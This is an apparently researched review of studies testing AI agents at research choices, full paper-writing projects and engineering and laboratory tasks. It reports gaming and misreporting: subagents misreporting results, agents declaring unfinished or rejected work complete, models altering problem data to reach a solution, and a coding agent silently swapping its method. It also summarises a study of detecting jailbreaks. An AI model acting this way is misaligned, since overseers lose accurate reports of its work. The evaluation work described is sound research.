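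Kanke's figure of 44% for obvious follow-ups comes from a more direct check, in which all six models each listed ten follow-ups after reading only the paper. An experiment counted as obvious if it matched an entry on any of the lists. For one paper about a faster way of generating text, the four larger models all listed the same follow-up first, a check of a correctness argument, both alone and as teams. Across all the papers, about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

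An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent wrote first worked about as well. The ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -8 to 15, so a useful advantage is still possible. The top-ranked experiment was also the first one written in 47% of cases. Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first and to rank highly the experiments that were likely to pass their thresholds. Top-ranked experiments passed 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those ranked last.

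Passing is weak evidence that an experiment was worth running, because each proposal set its own threshold. Four proposals on another paper tested the same claim, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of equal size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the claim, but only three of the proposals passed. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and the one that failed had set it at 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did, and passed half as often.

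Kanke scored the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw the paper and the five plans but none of the agents' reading or reasoning, did about as well. The agents' searches of the literature and code therefore gave them no measurable advantage in predicting their own experiments.

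Teams cost $23.93 per set of five experiments, and single researchers cost $15.31. The teams produced 0.71 more experiments per set that were sound, valuable and new, but the interval, -0.10 to 1.52, includes zero. The improvement was largest for the two smaller models, where a team cost about as much as a single researcher.

The study has one author and covers seven papers from one field, and each combination of model, paper and set-up ran only once. Models made every judgement of quality, and two of the three auditors were among the models under test. The auditors saw the outcomes before they rated an experiment's value. They also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so an agent with more adventurous taste might have agreed with them less. The two judges of novelty often disagreed, with one calling 387 experiments distinct from earlier work and the other 298. The agents knew that all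 five experiments would run, so their rankings didn't affect which experiments were carried out.

### How well experts predict which idea works

Neither of these studies shows how people would have chosen. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts and models pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. For 45 pairs on language processing, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two thirds had published on their assigned topic.

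The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Picking the best expert for each topic in hindsight, using the same pairs, raised the figure only to 60.0%. The experts were often misled when the worse idea had more mathematics.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 29 pairs right (64.4%), while the experts' majority got 22 and the best experts got 27, only two fewer than the trained system. The full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence that the pairs were predictable, because the trained system got 77% of them right. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, and other leading models of the time were also near chance.

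Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes improved it, but training it on its own explanations did not. Wen and colleagues tried the latter using only the written reasoning that had led to right answers, and they saw no gain, probably because the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their teacher the answer, but they had far fewer outcomes to learn from, with only 195 questions in each half. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that training on past results helps. Cheaper models trained this way matched or beat frontier models on pairs built from public leaderboards.

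Experts did somewhat better in a 2026 test, but newer models still beat them. In *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people and models read descriptions of an artificial dataset and three ways of training a small network on it, then predict which will give the best result. Ten machine-learning researchers answered 50 questions each. They got 51.0% right on average, against 33.3% for guessing, and the best of them got 66.0%. The leading models got about 76% on the full set of 500 questions, without any special training.

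A simple statistical formula, trained on questions of the same kind, scored 74.2% by weighing 87 features of each question. It too beat every researcher, which is consistent with a review cited by Kahneman and Klein in which formulas usually matched or beat experts. The researchers also did not visibly improve as they went through the questions.

People beat the models only at comparing network designs with everything else held fixed. The best researcher got 65% of these questions right, while the leading models got 58% to 61% and GPT-6 Astra got only 38%. If these comparisons made up a third of the 50 questions, as they do in the full set, that researcher answered only about 17, too few to show that people are better at such comparisons.

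These results suggest that experienced researchers can't reliably tell which method will win. But the task was to choose between two short descriptions in nine minutes, and a researcher would normally ask questions, look at the data or run a small test before choosing.

### Bad judgement and unavoidable uncertainty

A prediction can be wrong even when the judgement behind it was sound. If the available evidence gives one direction a 60% chance of being better, someone with perfect judgement will choose it and still be wrong 40% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the model overlooked something, or that the evidence was too weak for anyone to predict the outcome reliably.

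The experts' 48.9% alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. If Wen and colleagues' trained system can predict the outcomes of such pairs, the descriptions must contain some predictive information. But the direct comparison covered only 45 pairs, so it is hard to say how much of that information the experts missed.

The levels in TASTE-BENCH roughly separate the two causes. The fall to 21.0% is poor evidence of bad judgement, because the deciding evidence at those forks came later. The errors in the first two rows are more informative, because GPT-5.5 had judged the evidence at those forks to be sufficient already. Those rows account for about 125 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 210 misses, although its error rate was highest where the evidence came late.

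But GPT-5.5 had the right answer when it assigned the levels, and hints often look clearer in hindsight. The labels are also uncertain, because each direction usually has only one recorded outcome, and the direction with better odds sometimes does worse. Running both directions many times from the same fork would show how often that happens. Asking experts to choose without seeing the outcomes could show whether the hints were enough.

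Ren and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty from their test. They kept a question only if the same option won in all ten runs with different random seeds, so a lucky run cannot explain a wrong answer. They also paired questions that had the same three options but different datasets. When the two datasets had different winners, the models got only 46% to 50% of the answers right. A model that ignored the data and always picked one of the two winners would get exactly half. The models changed their choice in only 6% to 23% of all pairs. This is probably the clearest evidence of poor judgement in any of these studies, because the models had the information that decided the outcome and mostly did not use it.

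In a third test, reported in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models forecast how much each of 288 changes would raise or lower the scores of existing solutions to eight old Kaggle tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, but its forecasts accounted for only 49% of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. The models that proposed the changes had been told to make half of them harmful, which may have made the direction easier to guess than it would be when an agent is choosing among ideas that are all meant to help.

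Here too, luck explains little of the error. When a different model implemented the same idea, 58 of 66 results were nearly identical. More reasoning also helped the three strongest models, with Opus 5.5's share of explained variation rising from 35% to 49%, so at least some of the remaining uncertainty could be resolved. Ren and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from longer reasoning, so its value seems to depend on the question. Bansal and colleagues showed the models the exact code change, and longer reasoning may help more with working through its effects than with choosing between two brief descriptions.

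When an agent cannot settle a question by reasoning, it can sometimes gather more evidence. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a model that chose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the choosing model could also run small pilot experiments first, the score reached 0.729. Both gains are modest, but even imperfect predictions seem useful when an agent cannot run every candidate.

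### Who sets the research agenda

People still seem to make the largest choices of direction. METR assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories in early 2026 and, according to Kanke, saw no sign that any of the four left its research priorities or its spending to agents.

Agents can still influence those agendas, since the experiments they suggest and the results they write up can affect what people decide to do next. The fact that people still make the decision also doesn't show that agents would choose badly. A laboratory that picks the wrong direction may lose months of work, so it has good reason to be slow to hand over the decision.

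## Open research questions without a score

In a real project, the same researcher makes all of these choices, from the first hypothesis to the decision that the paper is finished, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Kirgis and colleagues had agents carry out whole projects in what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

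The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The graders rejected both of the papers that the agents wrote.

### The questions and the budget

The Personas question is about a language model's stable habits, such as cheerfulness or caution. If developers train a model further on cheerful text and subtract its old weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its new ones, the difference is a direction that should make the model more cheerful. The agent had to find out whether such directions could work like coordinates for measuring a persona, changing one trait without disturbing the others, or combining several traits. It also had to test whether the directions affected a behaviour it had not trained directly.

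The TabPFN question is a version of the detector problem from the hospital example, with tables instead of X-rays. TabPFN is a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for new rows in a single pass, without further training. The detector had to raise an alarm when accuracy dropped and stay quiet when it didn't, for instance after a hospital switched from pounds to kilograms. The agent could inspect the model's internals, and the agent's detection method had to use something specific to this type of model.

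Both agents ran Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for graphics processors. The agents could search the web, delegate work to subagents (further copies of the model with their own instructions) and check their remaining time and money at any point. They could get feedback on drafts from three external AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts.

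### What the graders thought

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

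Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median forecast gave an agent a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the 11 who answered a question about error loops, 9 expected an agent to get stuck in one, but the agents repaired crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers.

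The graders also liked parts of the work. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. Africa singled out a result from training models only on the style of harmful answers. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of such answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent saw no wider misbehaviour when it trained on style alone. Africa had not seen this result in any published paper. However, he suspected that the agent's small training sets were largely why it had failed to produce misbehaviour, so the finding may not hold up.

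Nguyen respected only one result, a simple detector based on the model's confidence, which beat two published methods on artificial shifts. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones. Guessing would give 0.5. Nguyen thought the detector largely copied earlier work.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favoured approaches. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, a comment he would have left out of a real review. Such bias may have lowered the agents' scores by a point, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

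The lack of an expert baseline is a bigger problem. Nobody gave a researcher the same six days and budget, and the original authors had worked for months. The grades show that the papers fell well below the standard of a good conference, but not how much better a person would have done in the same time.

### How one project narrowed

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside about 42 hours for exploration. It dropped two of the methods after a quick test of the first gave some encouraging results, and it finished exploring after five hours.

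Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this, because their pilot agents had also settled too early. They told the new agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a critic subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The critic approved the Personas agent's exploration on the first try.

The agent aimed to show that trained traits carry over to behaviour it had not trained. An early test found no effect, and the agent gave up this goal within ten hours of starting. It then used its computing time to repeat the negative result on models of several sizes and from two families. When the draft scored 3 out of 10 in the first self-review, the agent ran the stronger experiments that the review called for. One of them compared changing the weights with a rival way of steering the model, using the same training budget for both. Changing the weights was no better, so the paper's main claim no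 longer held.

The agent declared the paper finished even though its own reviewer still rated it below the acceptance threshold. During the 24-hour extension, it tried a new method in a nine-hour test on three processors. The test failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

An experienced researcher might have done much the same work in a different order. A fair comparison with the main rival should have come near the start, because it was the experiment most likely to show that the paper wasn't viable. Trying a bold new method on the second day would also have left time to try another if it failed.

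The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Its critic refused approval twice, which extended the exploration into the second day. Even so, the agent committed to its main finding, that detectors using the model's internal workings offered no advantage, about 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

Both agents rejected good hypotheses after tests that were too small to be informative. Suppose a detector catches 70% of harmful shifts, while guessing would catch 50%. In a test with only ten harmful shifts, the detector has about a 15% chance of catching five or fewer and appearing no better than guessing. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea each time, so discarding ideas on so little evidence tended to leave them with the weakest one.

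### The standard for a publishable paper

After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues grouped the agents' failures into five categories. The first was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The agents were aiming for a NeurIPS-quality paper, but they relied on evidence the graders found unconvincing.

The Personas agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that it seemed to have picked by hand. It mainly measured each trait by the share of a model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. This is close to circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. Africa suggested starting from an established set of traits, such as psychologists' five-factor model.

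The TabPFN agent used real tables but created most of the shifts itself, and used naturally shifted data only in its last experiments. It also wrote its own version of one rival detector, although the original code was public, so it may have appeared to win partly because its copy was poor. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried do not work, so the agent was right to drop them. His main objection was that it concluded from these few failures that every signal would fail, which he called "proof by example".

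The agents were more careful about individual results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every error. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes similar behaviour in a much larger experiment, where 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Even if this kind of checking makes every number in a paper correct, the research question may still be uninteresting.

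### Criticism answered with caveats

None of the agents' self-reviews recommended acceptance. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its reviewer returned a "weak reject" every time. The reviews included many of the faults that the graders later found, such as the hand-picked traits and the general claim based on a few failed signals.

The agents usually responded to reviewers' objections by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. If a reviewer objected that six failed statistics proved nothing general, a researcher could instead have looked for a better statistic, designed a stronger test or asked a different question. The narrower, more qualified claims made the papers more honest but less interesting and harder to read. In one self-review, an agent complained of a 40-line block of hedges written to argue with imaginary reviewers.

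Part of the problem was that the reviews listed serious and trivial faults side by side. The weaknesses listed in the Personas self-reviews rose from 10 to 20 over four rounds, while the Africa self-review listed seven. An agent that treats 20 complaints as equally important can fix most of them and leave the fatal one unfixed. The self-reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving weak rejects to papers that the graders rejected outright.

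The agents also gave too much weight to praise. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an external tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite the other reviews. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on that tool alone. The rejections also don't show that the self-reviewer could recognise good research, because it never saw a good paper and may reject every paper.

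Criticism can improve an agent's methods without changing its direction. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted most of them. In one run, the agent stopped measuring smoothness and instead measured false alarms and misses on data from later years. The critic's points changed how the agent measured or compared something in every run, but they never changed which research question it pursued. The questions may have been worth keeping, so this is only weak evidence that agents commit to a question too early.

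Kirgis and colleagues call the second failure a lack of creative problem solving, but they disagree among themselves about its cause. Some attribute it to poor reasoning, and others to epistemic lock-in, where an agent can no longer consider framings other than its first. The first hypotheses were good, which counts against a general lack of ideas. If lock-in were the cause, a fresh copy of the model given only the question and the failed results might find a better approach. The agents rarely used fresh copies this way, so the runs cannot settle the cause.

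### Starting over

The two agents constantly backtracked locally, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither backtracked at the project level after the first day. The harness didn't prevent this, because the agents could start subagents without the failed work in their context, and they routinely used subagents for other jobs.

The TabPFN agent changed its goal instead. After its detectors failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

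Having to submit something may explain why the agent eventually submitted a weak paper, but not why it stopped looking for a seventh approach on the second day. A person who had to submit something by Friday might draft the negative result as a fallback and spend the rest of the week looking for a better idea.

### Unspent budgets and forgotten rules

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports final spending of $1,130 and $1,235, each about 40% of the budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The agents often checked their remaining time and money and were encouraged to use them up, so they knew they could keep working.

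Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by and about people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, while seven hours may be too little for a person to rethink one. The unspent money may also result from the other failures, since an agent that treats its project as finished has little to spend it on. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would have helped.

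The fifth failure is instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and later stops following it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents also ignored the rules on exploration time. Each had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best reviewing tool they had, but the TabPFN agent never used it. A person would probably have kept a checklist and gone through it before submitting.

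Long runs make such lapses likely. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically replaces older material with a summary, which can leave out a rule. The bug in OpenClaw made this worse because each crash forced the session to restart from the project files. The TabPFN run restarted 14 times and the Personas run five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, since both papers were poor in similar ways. However, the agent that forgot its paid review was the one in the TabPFN run, which restarted more often.

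### The model or the harness

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan presented the study in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where a reader objected that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the harness as much as on the model. The collaborators had similar doubts. If an agent failed to produce even a novel and defensible answer, three of the twelve expected a better harness could have fixed this, and eight thought it might.

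To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. They added a loop that gave the agent a new review of its paper and sent it back to work whenever it stopped with budget left. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses and began to scale up one candidate only when little remained. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

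With the new harness, the agent therefore made the opposite budgeting error. The experiments were again too small, and the paper again reported a negative finding with no new contribution. The one clear improvement was that the agent found and used a dataset with a real shift. Because the main failures recurred, a fault specific to OpenClaw is unlikely to explain them, but Kirgis and colleagues spent less effort tuning the second harness, and a purpose-built one might do better.

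More reasoning helped somewhat. In two pilot runs on the same questions, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, skimmed the literature and returned almost unreadable papers within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues judged these papers too poor to send to the graders. The final runs had better literature reviews and better writing but the same main failures.

The team also asked a stronger model, Fable 5, to improve the harness using the logs of the pilot runs. Fable 5 repeated one of the agents' mistakes by drawing broad conclusions from a single case, and it swapped rules in and out without addressing the underlying problems. An outside expert cited in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, still thought that a harness with firmer constraints could solve some of these problems. The team was still working on the harness at the time.

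Five runs on two questions, including the pilots, are a very small sample, but agents have also done badly in larger tests. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave nine agents open problems from US national laboratories, and none of their 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions.

Members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the questions they chose and how they read the logs. They disclosed this, included co-authors who disagree with them, and published the expert reviews. The five failure modes depend more on the team's views than the grades do, because the team identified the failure modes through its own interpretation of long logs.

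Newer models have also come out since the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models may well do better, but the age of Opus 4.8 does not explain why its results here differ so much from its results in TasteVal, where it finished about level with the best experts and was only somewhat less efficient. TasteVal gave the agent a well-defined problem and a reliable score, while the shadow evaluations left it to decide what would count as an answer. The harnesses and grading standards also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

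### Four earlier attempts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports some of the same failures with older models. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the different stages of research, while Claude Code wrote the programs and papers. The system and its human operators used more than 135 published papers to arrive at four ideas to pursue. Three of the ideas failed during implementation or evaluation.

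These agents had much more trouble with engineering than Opus 4.8 did. One project was meant to test planning by searching through a learned simulation of the environment. When training timed out with 1% of the steps complete, the coding agent replaced the planner with a simpler standard method, so the project no longer tested its original idea. In another case, the baseline performed 95% below established results, which made any comparison with it meaningless. A researcher would have fixed the baseline first, but the system went on testing its hypothesis.

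The successful project tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, could reveal jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). It needed no model training, and *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* attributes its success partly to this simplicity, which made errors recoverable.

After the method failed, the system investigated why. It found that models with strong safety training tend to refuse in nearly identical words, which the method treats as a sign that nothing is wrong. Better safety training could therefore make the detector worse. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers rated it a borderline accept.

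The TabPFN agent also got a negative result, but it mostly showed that several signals had failed, whereas the jailbreak paper offered a reason for the failure that other researchers could test and use. Changing the goal after a failed experiment can therefore be good research. But the paper's acceptance is weak evidence that agents can do this alone, because people chose the ideas, guided the system with prompts during the work and toned down its claims.

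Trehan and Chopra also ended most of the failed experiments themselves, so the system's agent for deciding whether to revise an idea or its hypotheses seldom ran.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much people help agents in everyday work at a laboratory. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents were succeeding more often than at the start of the year, but they needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

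Even a moderate need for help adds up over a long project. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing each task without an intervention, and the tasks were independent, it would complete ten in a row without help about once in a thousand attempts. Real tasks aren't independent, and a researcher may step in to save time or because the plan has changed, so this estimate doesn't show how often an agent would have failed if left alone.

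OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This probably left out many of the most open-ended tasks, where success is hardest to establish. The company says its systems now work at the level of a research intern, which it defines as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its researchers still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the text its coding agents produce.

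## Engineering design and experimental science

A machine-learning agent usually tests an idea by running a script, so a bad idea wastes only some computing time. If an agent designs a part for people to build or an experiment for a laboratory to run, each test can take days and use up material, so the agent can run far fewer tests. Physical designs also have to meet hard constraints, and a part that violates one of them is useless even if it is good in other ways.

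### A light bracket that fails

The steel bracket in the earlier search example had to be at least 10 mm wide, and its stress could not exceed 150 newtons per square millimetre. In whole millimetres, the lightest bracket that met both conditions was 10 mm wide and 9 mm thick. Suppose its tip may also sag by no more than 0.5 mm. For a steel bar of this length under this load, the sag in millimetres is about

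4,000 / (b h³),

with the width b and thickness h in millimetres. An evaluator scores each design by the weight it saves. The starting bracket, with a cross-section of 160 mm², gets 0, and a bracket half as heavy would get 1. Any design that breaks a limit gets 0.

| Width × thickness (mm) | Cross-section (mm²) | Stress (N/mm²) | Sag (mm) | Score before checks | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
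| 20 × 8 | 160 | 94 | 0.391 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 × 7 | 119 | 144 | 0.686 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 120 | 0.400 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 11 × 9 | 99 | 135 | 0.499 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 × 9 | 90 | 148 | 0.549 | 0.88 | 0 |

The lightest bracket scores best before the checks, but it sags too much. With the checks in place, the 11 by 9 bracket scores best.

An experienced engineer would probably reject the winner too. If the bar came out 0.05 mm too thin, it would sag by 0.507 mm and exceed the limit. The 10 by 10 bracket is 1% heavier but leaves much more room for error. The engineer might also ask whether anyone will lean on the bracket, since another 100 newtons would raise the stress in the 10 by 10 version from 120 to 180. The brief mentions neither manufacturing errors nor leaning, because people who write briefs for engineers expect them to consider both.

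Most designs also have several objectives. An aluminium bar 10 mm wide and 14 mm thick would meet the sag limit at about half the weight of the 10 by 10 steel one, but it would take up more room and probably cost more. A program can't choose between the two bars until somebody decides how much extra space and money the weight saving is worth.

### How often solutions are feasible

*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) measured how often language models produced usable solutions to engineering problems. Its 53 open-ended problems were adapted from published studies in areas such as scheduling, planning and control. A solution counted as feasible if it fit the data and met every mandatory physical, safety and operating constraint. Programs checked the numbers, and human experts confirmed the verdicts.

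Infeasible solutions tended to fail in one of four ways. Some used impressive terms without defining variables or equations. Others changed the data to make the problem solvable, broke physical laws (for example, by exceeding a device's capacity), or added so many restrictions that no solution remained.

EngiAgent divides the work among five agents, which analyse the problem, model it, verify the model, solve it and evaluate the result. A coordinator sends each error back to whichever agent can best fix it.

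| Model | Best earlier agent | EngiAgent, fixed order | EngiAgent, with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 47% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 40% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 68% | 75% |

The agents already achieved most of the gain when they worked in a fixed order. In tests with GPT-4o, feasibility fell sharply without the verifier, which compares the model with the original problem. The comparison probably overstates EngiAgent's advantage, because Zhou and colleagues had to adapt the earlier agents from other kinds of work, such as data science. All three models are also old now.

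With GPT-4o, one of the earlier agents produced numerical answers to 33 of the 53 problems, but only three were feasible. Ratings of the text were a poor guide to feasibility, since many infeasible solutions scored well for being clear and coherent. The feasibility rates cover only specified constraints, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would think of the missing ones.

### Work in professional software

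In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the programs that engineers use to design parts, circuit boards and buildings. The benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, and seven models attempted 306 of the tasks. The agents either typed commands or used a mouse and keyboard on a screen. After each run, a checking program reopened the submitted files and measured them.

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Tasks attempted | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
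|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single software | Build, change or simulate a design in a given program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Software selection | Choose a suitable program, then do the task | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Vision-guided modelling | Build a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Design optimisation | Improve a design within constraints | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Cross-software coordination | Carry a design through several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
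| Open environment | Reach an engineering target with any software | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Scores run from 0 to 100. In every task type except design optimisation, a run succeeds only if it meets all of the task's requirements. An optimised design that passes a feasibility check gets a quality score between 0 and 1.

Across the seven models, 169 of the 231 optimisation runs scored zero, 53 earned partial marks and 9 earned full marks. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the zeros to infeasible designs, although on some tasks a feasible design that is no better than the starting one also scores zero. In one task, the agent had to shape a digital surface to match a target. Qwen3.8 Flash came fairly close, but it scored zero because its surface folded over itself and had other geometric faults.

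A partial score does not always mean that the agent improved the design. On the same surface task, the starting design scored 0.880. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 0.892, but Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a valid surface that scored 0.804, less than it would have scored by submitting the starting design unchanged.

Only Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on any optimisation task, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, came close on a circuit-board task with a score of 0.982. It moved four components to their target positions and shortened the wiring from 53 to 40 mm. However, the weighting of wire length against the other goals was already set, so the model did not have to choose it.

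Agents did worst on workflows that span multiple programs, succeeding in 6 of 168 runs. This may be partly because each stage adds another chance to fail. The average model completed about a third of the single-software tasks. If a workflow consisted of three such tasks with independent failures, an agent would finish about 4% of the time, close to the actual rate. This comparison is rough because the real workflows use two to four programs, and their stages may be easier or harder than the single-software tasks.

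Transferring files also causes errors. In one run, a drawing lost its scale during transfer to the next program. In another, the agent produced all 18 required files but misnamed a column, so the checking program could not read the diameter of a hole.

The open-environment tasks keep the same engineering targets but don't prescribe the programs, the order of the stages or the intermediate files. On the four targets that appeared in both forms, the agents failed all 28 coordination runs but succeeded in 13 of the 28 open runs. In one coordination run, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed because its log was 478 bytes long, below the 500-byte minimum. With a free choice of tools, it built a valid assembly for the same target in 41 steps. So the coordination scores partly measure how well agents follow delivery rules, including a minimum log length that few engineers would enforce so strictly.

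The strongest models mostly failed by stopping too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work complete in 87% of its failed runs, and Opus 5 in 74%. In one open-environment run, GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a mounting hole that should have been clear and declared the part finished. An engineer would normally measure the hole before approving the part.

### Agents under an engineer's supervision

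In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) gave an agent a narrower job at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components. The agent reads the company's documented method, inspects the incoming data and writes code to connect the tools. Verified engineering programs do the calculations, and an engineer supervises the work and remains responsible for the result.

The test case was a strength analysis of part of a jet engine after the engine manufacturer sent new loads. The new file had a different format, different names for points on the structure, and imperial instead of metric units. The manufacturer also wanted all forces in one direction multiplied by 1.04. A script written for the old file would stop at the new format, but the wrong units or a missing correction would produce no error message. If a script read pounds of force as newtons, every force would be less than a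 quarter of its true value.

The agent handled all four changes and produced correct results in ten repeated runs. But if the runs were independent, ten passes only show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least about 74%. For k passes in k runs, this lower limit is 0.05^(1/k), so showing 99% reliability would take 299 passes in a row.

Only two practising engineers took part in the trial, and they supervised the agent rather than competing with it. A company document set out the method and the task description stated the correction, so the agent already had experienced people's judgement in writing. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues warn that removing routine work may leave engineers with an exhausting supervisory role.

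None of these three studies compares agents with practising engineers on the same design brief. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (Liu, Abulawi and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer. Its agents used about 25,000 measurements to build a model of critical heat flux, the point at which a nuclear fuel rod suddenly sheds heat much less well. The model was about as accurate as one that human experts had built. But the comparison used a fixed measure, accuracy, and the experts had not worked under the agents' limits, so the result doesn't show who would do better with a vague brief.

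### Choosing laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, every measurement uses up part of the budget. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) contains six tests, called campaigns, built from published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent starts with some measured designs. In each of three or four rounds, it orders a fixed number of new measurements from a pool of candidates, sees the results and plans the next batch. It can measure at most 11% of the pool. At the end, it submits a program that predicts how well other designs will perform.

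In one campaign, a protein responds strongly to zinc and weakly to lead, and the agent looks for variants that do the opposite. It orders three batches of ten variants from a pool of 677, of which 58 qualify. It must pass two gates to succeed. The discovery gate requires at least 21 of the 30 measured variants to qualify. The learning gate requires the agent's program to rank 332 other variants well.

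The learning gate adds up how good the top k designs in the ranking really are, giving less weight to lower positions:

Σ max(y_i − τ, 0) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k.

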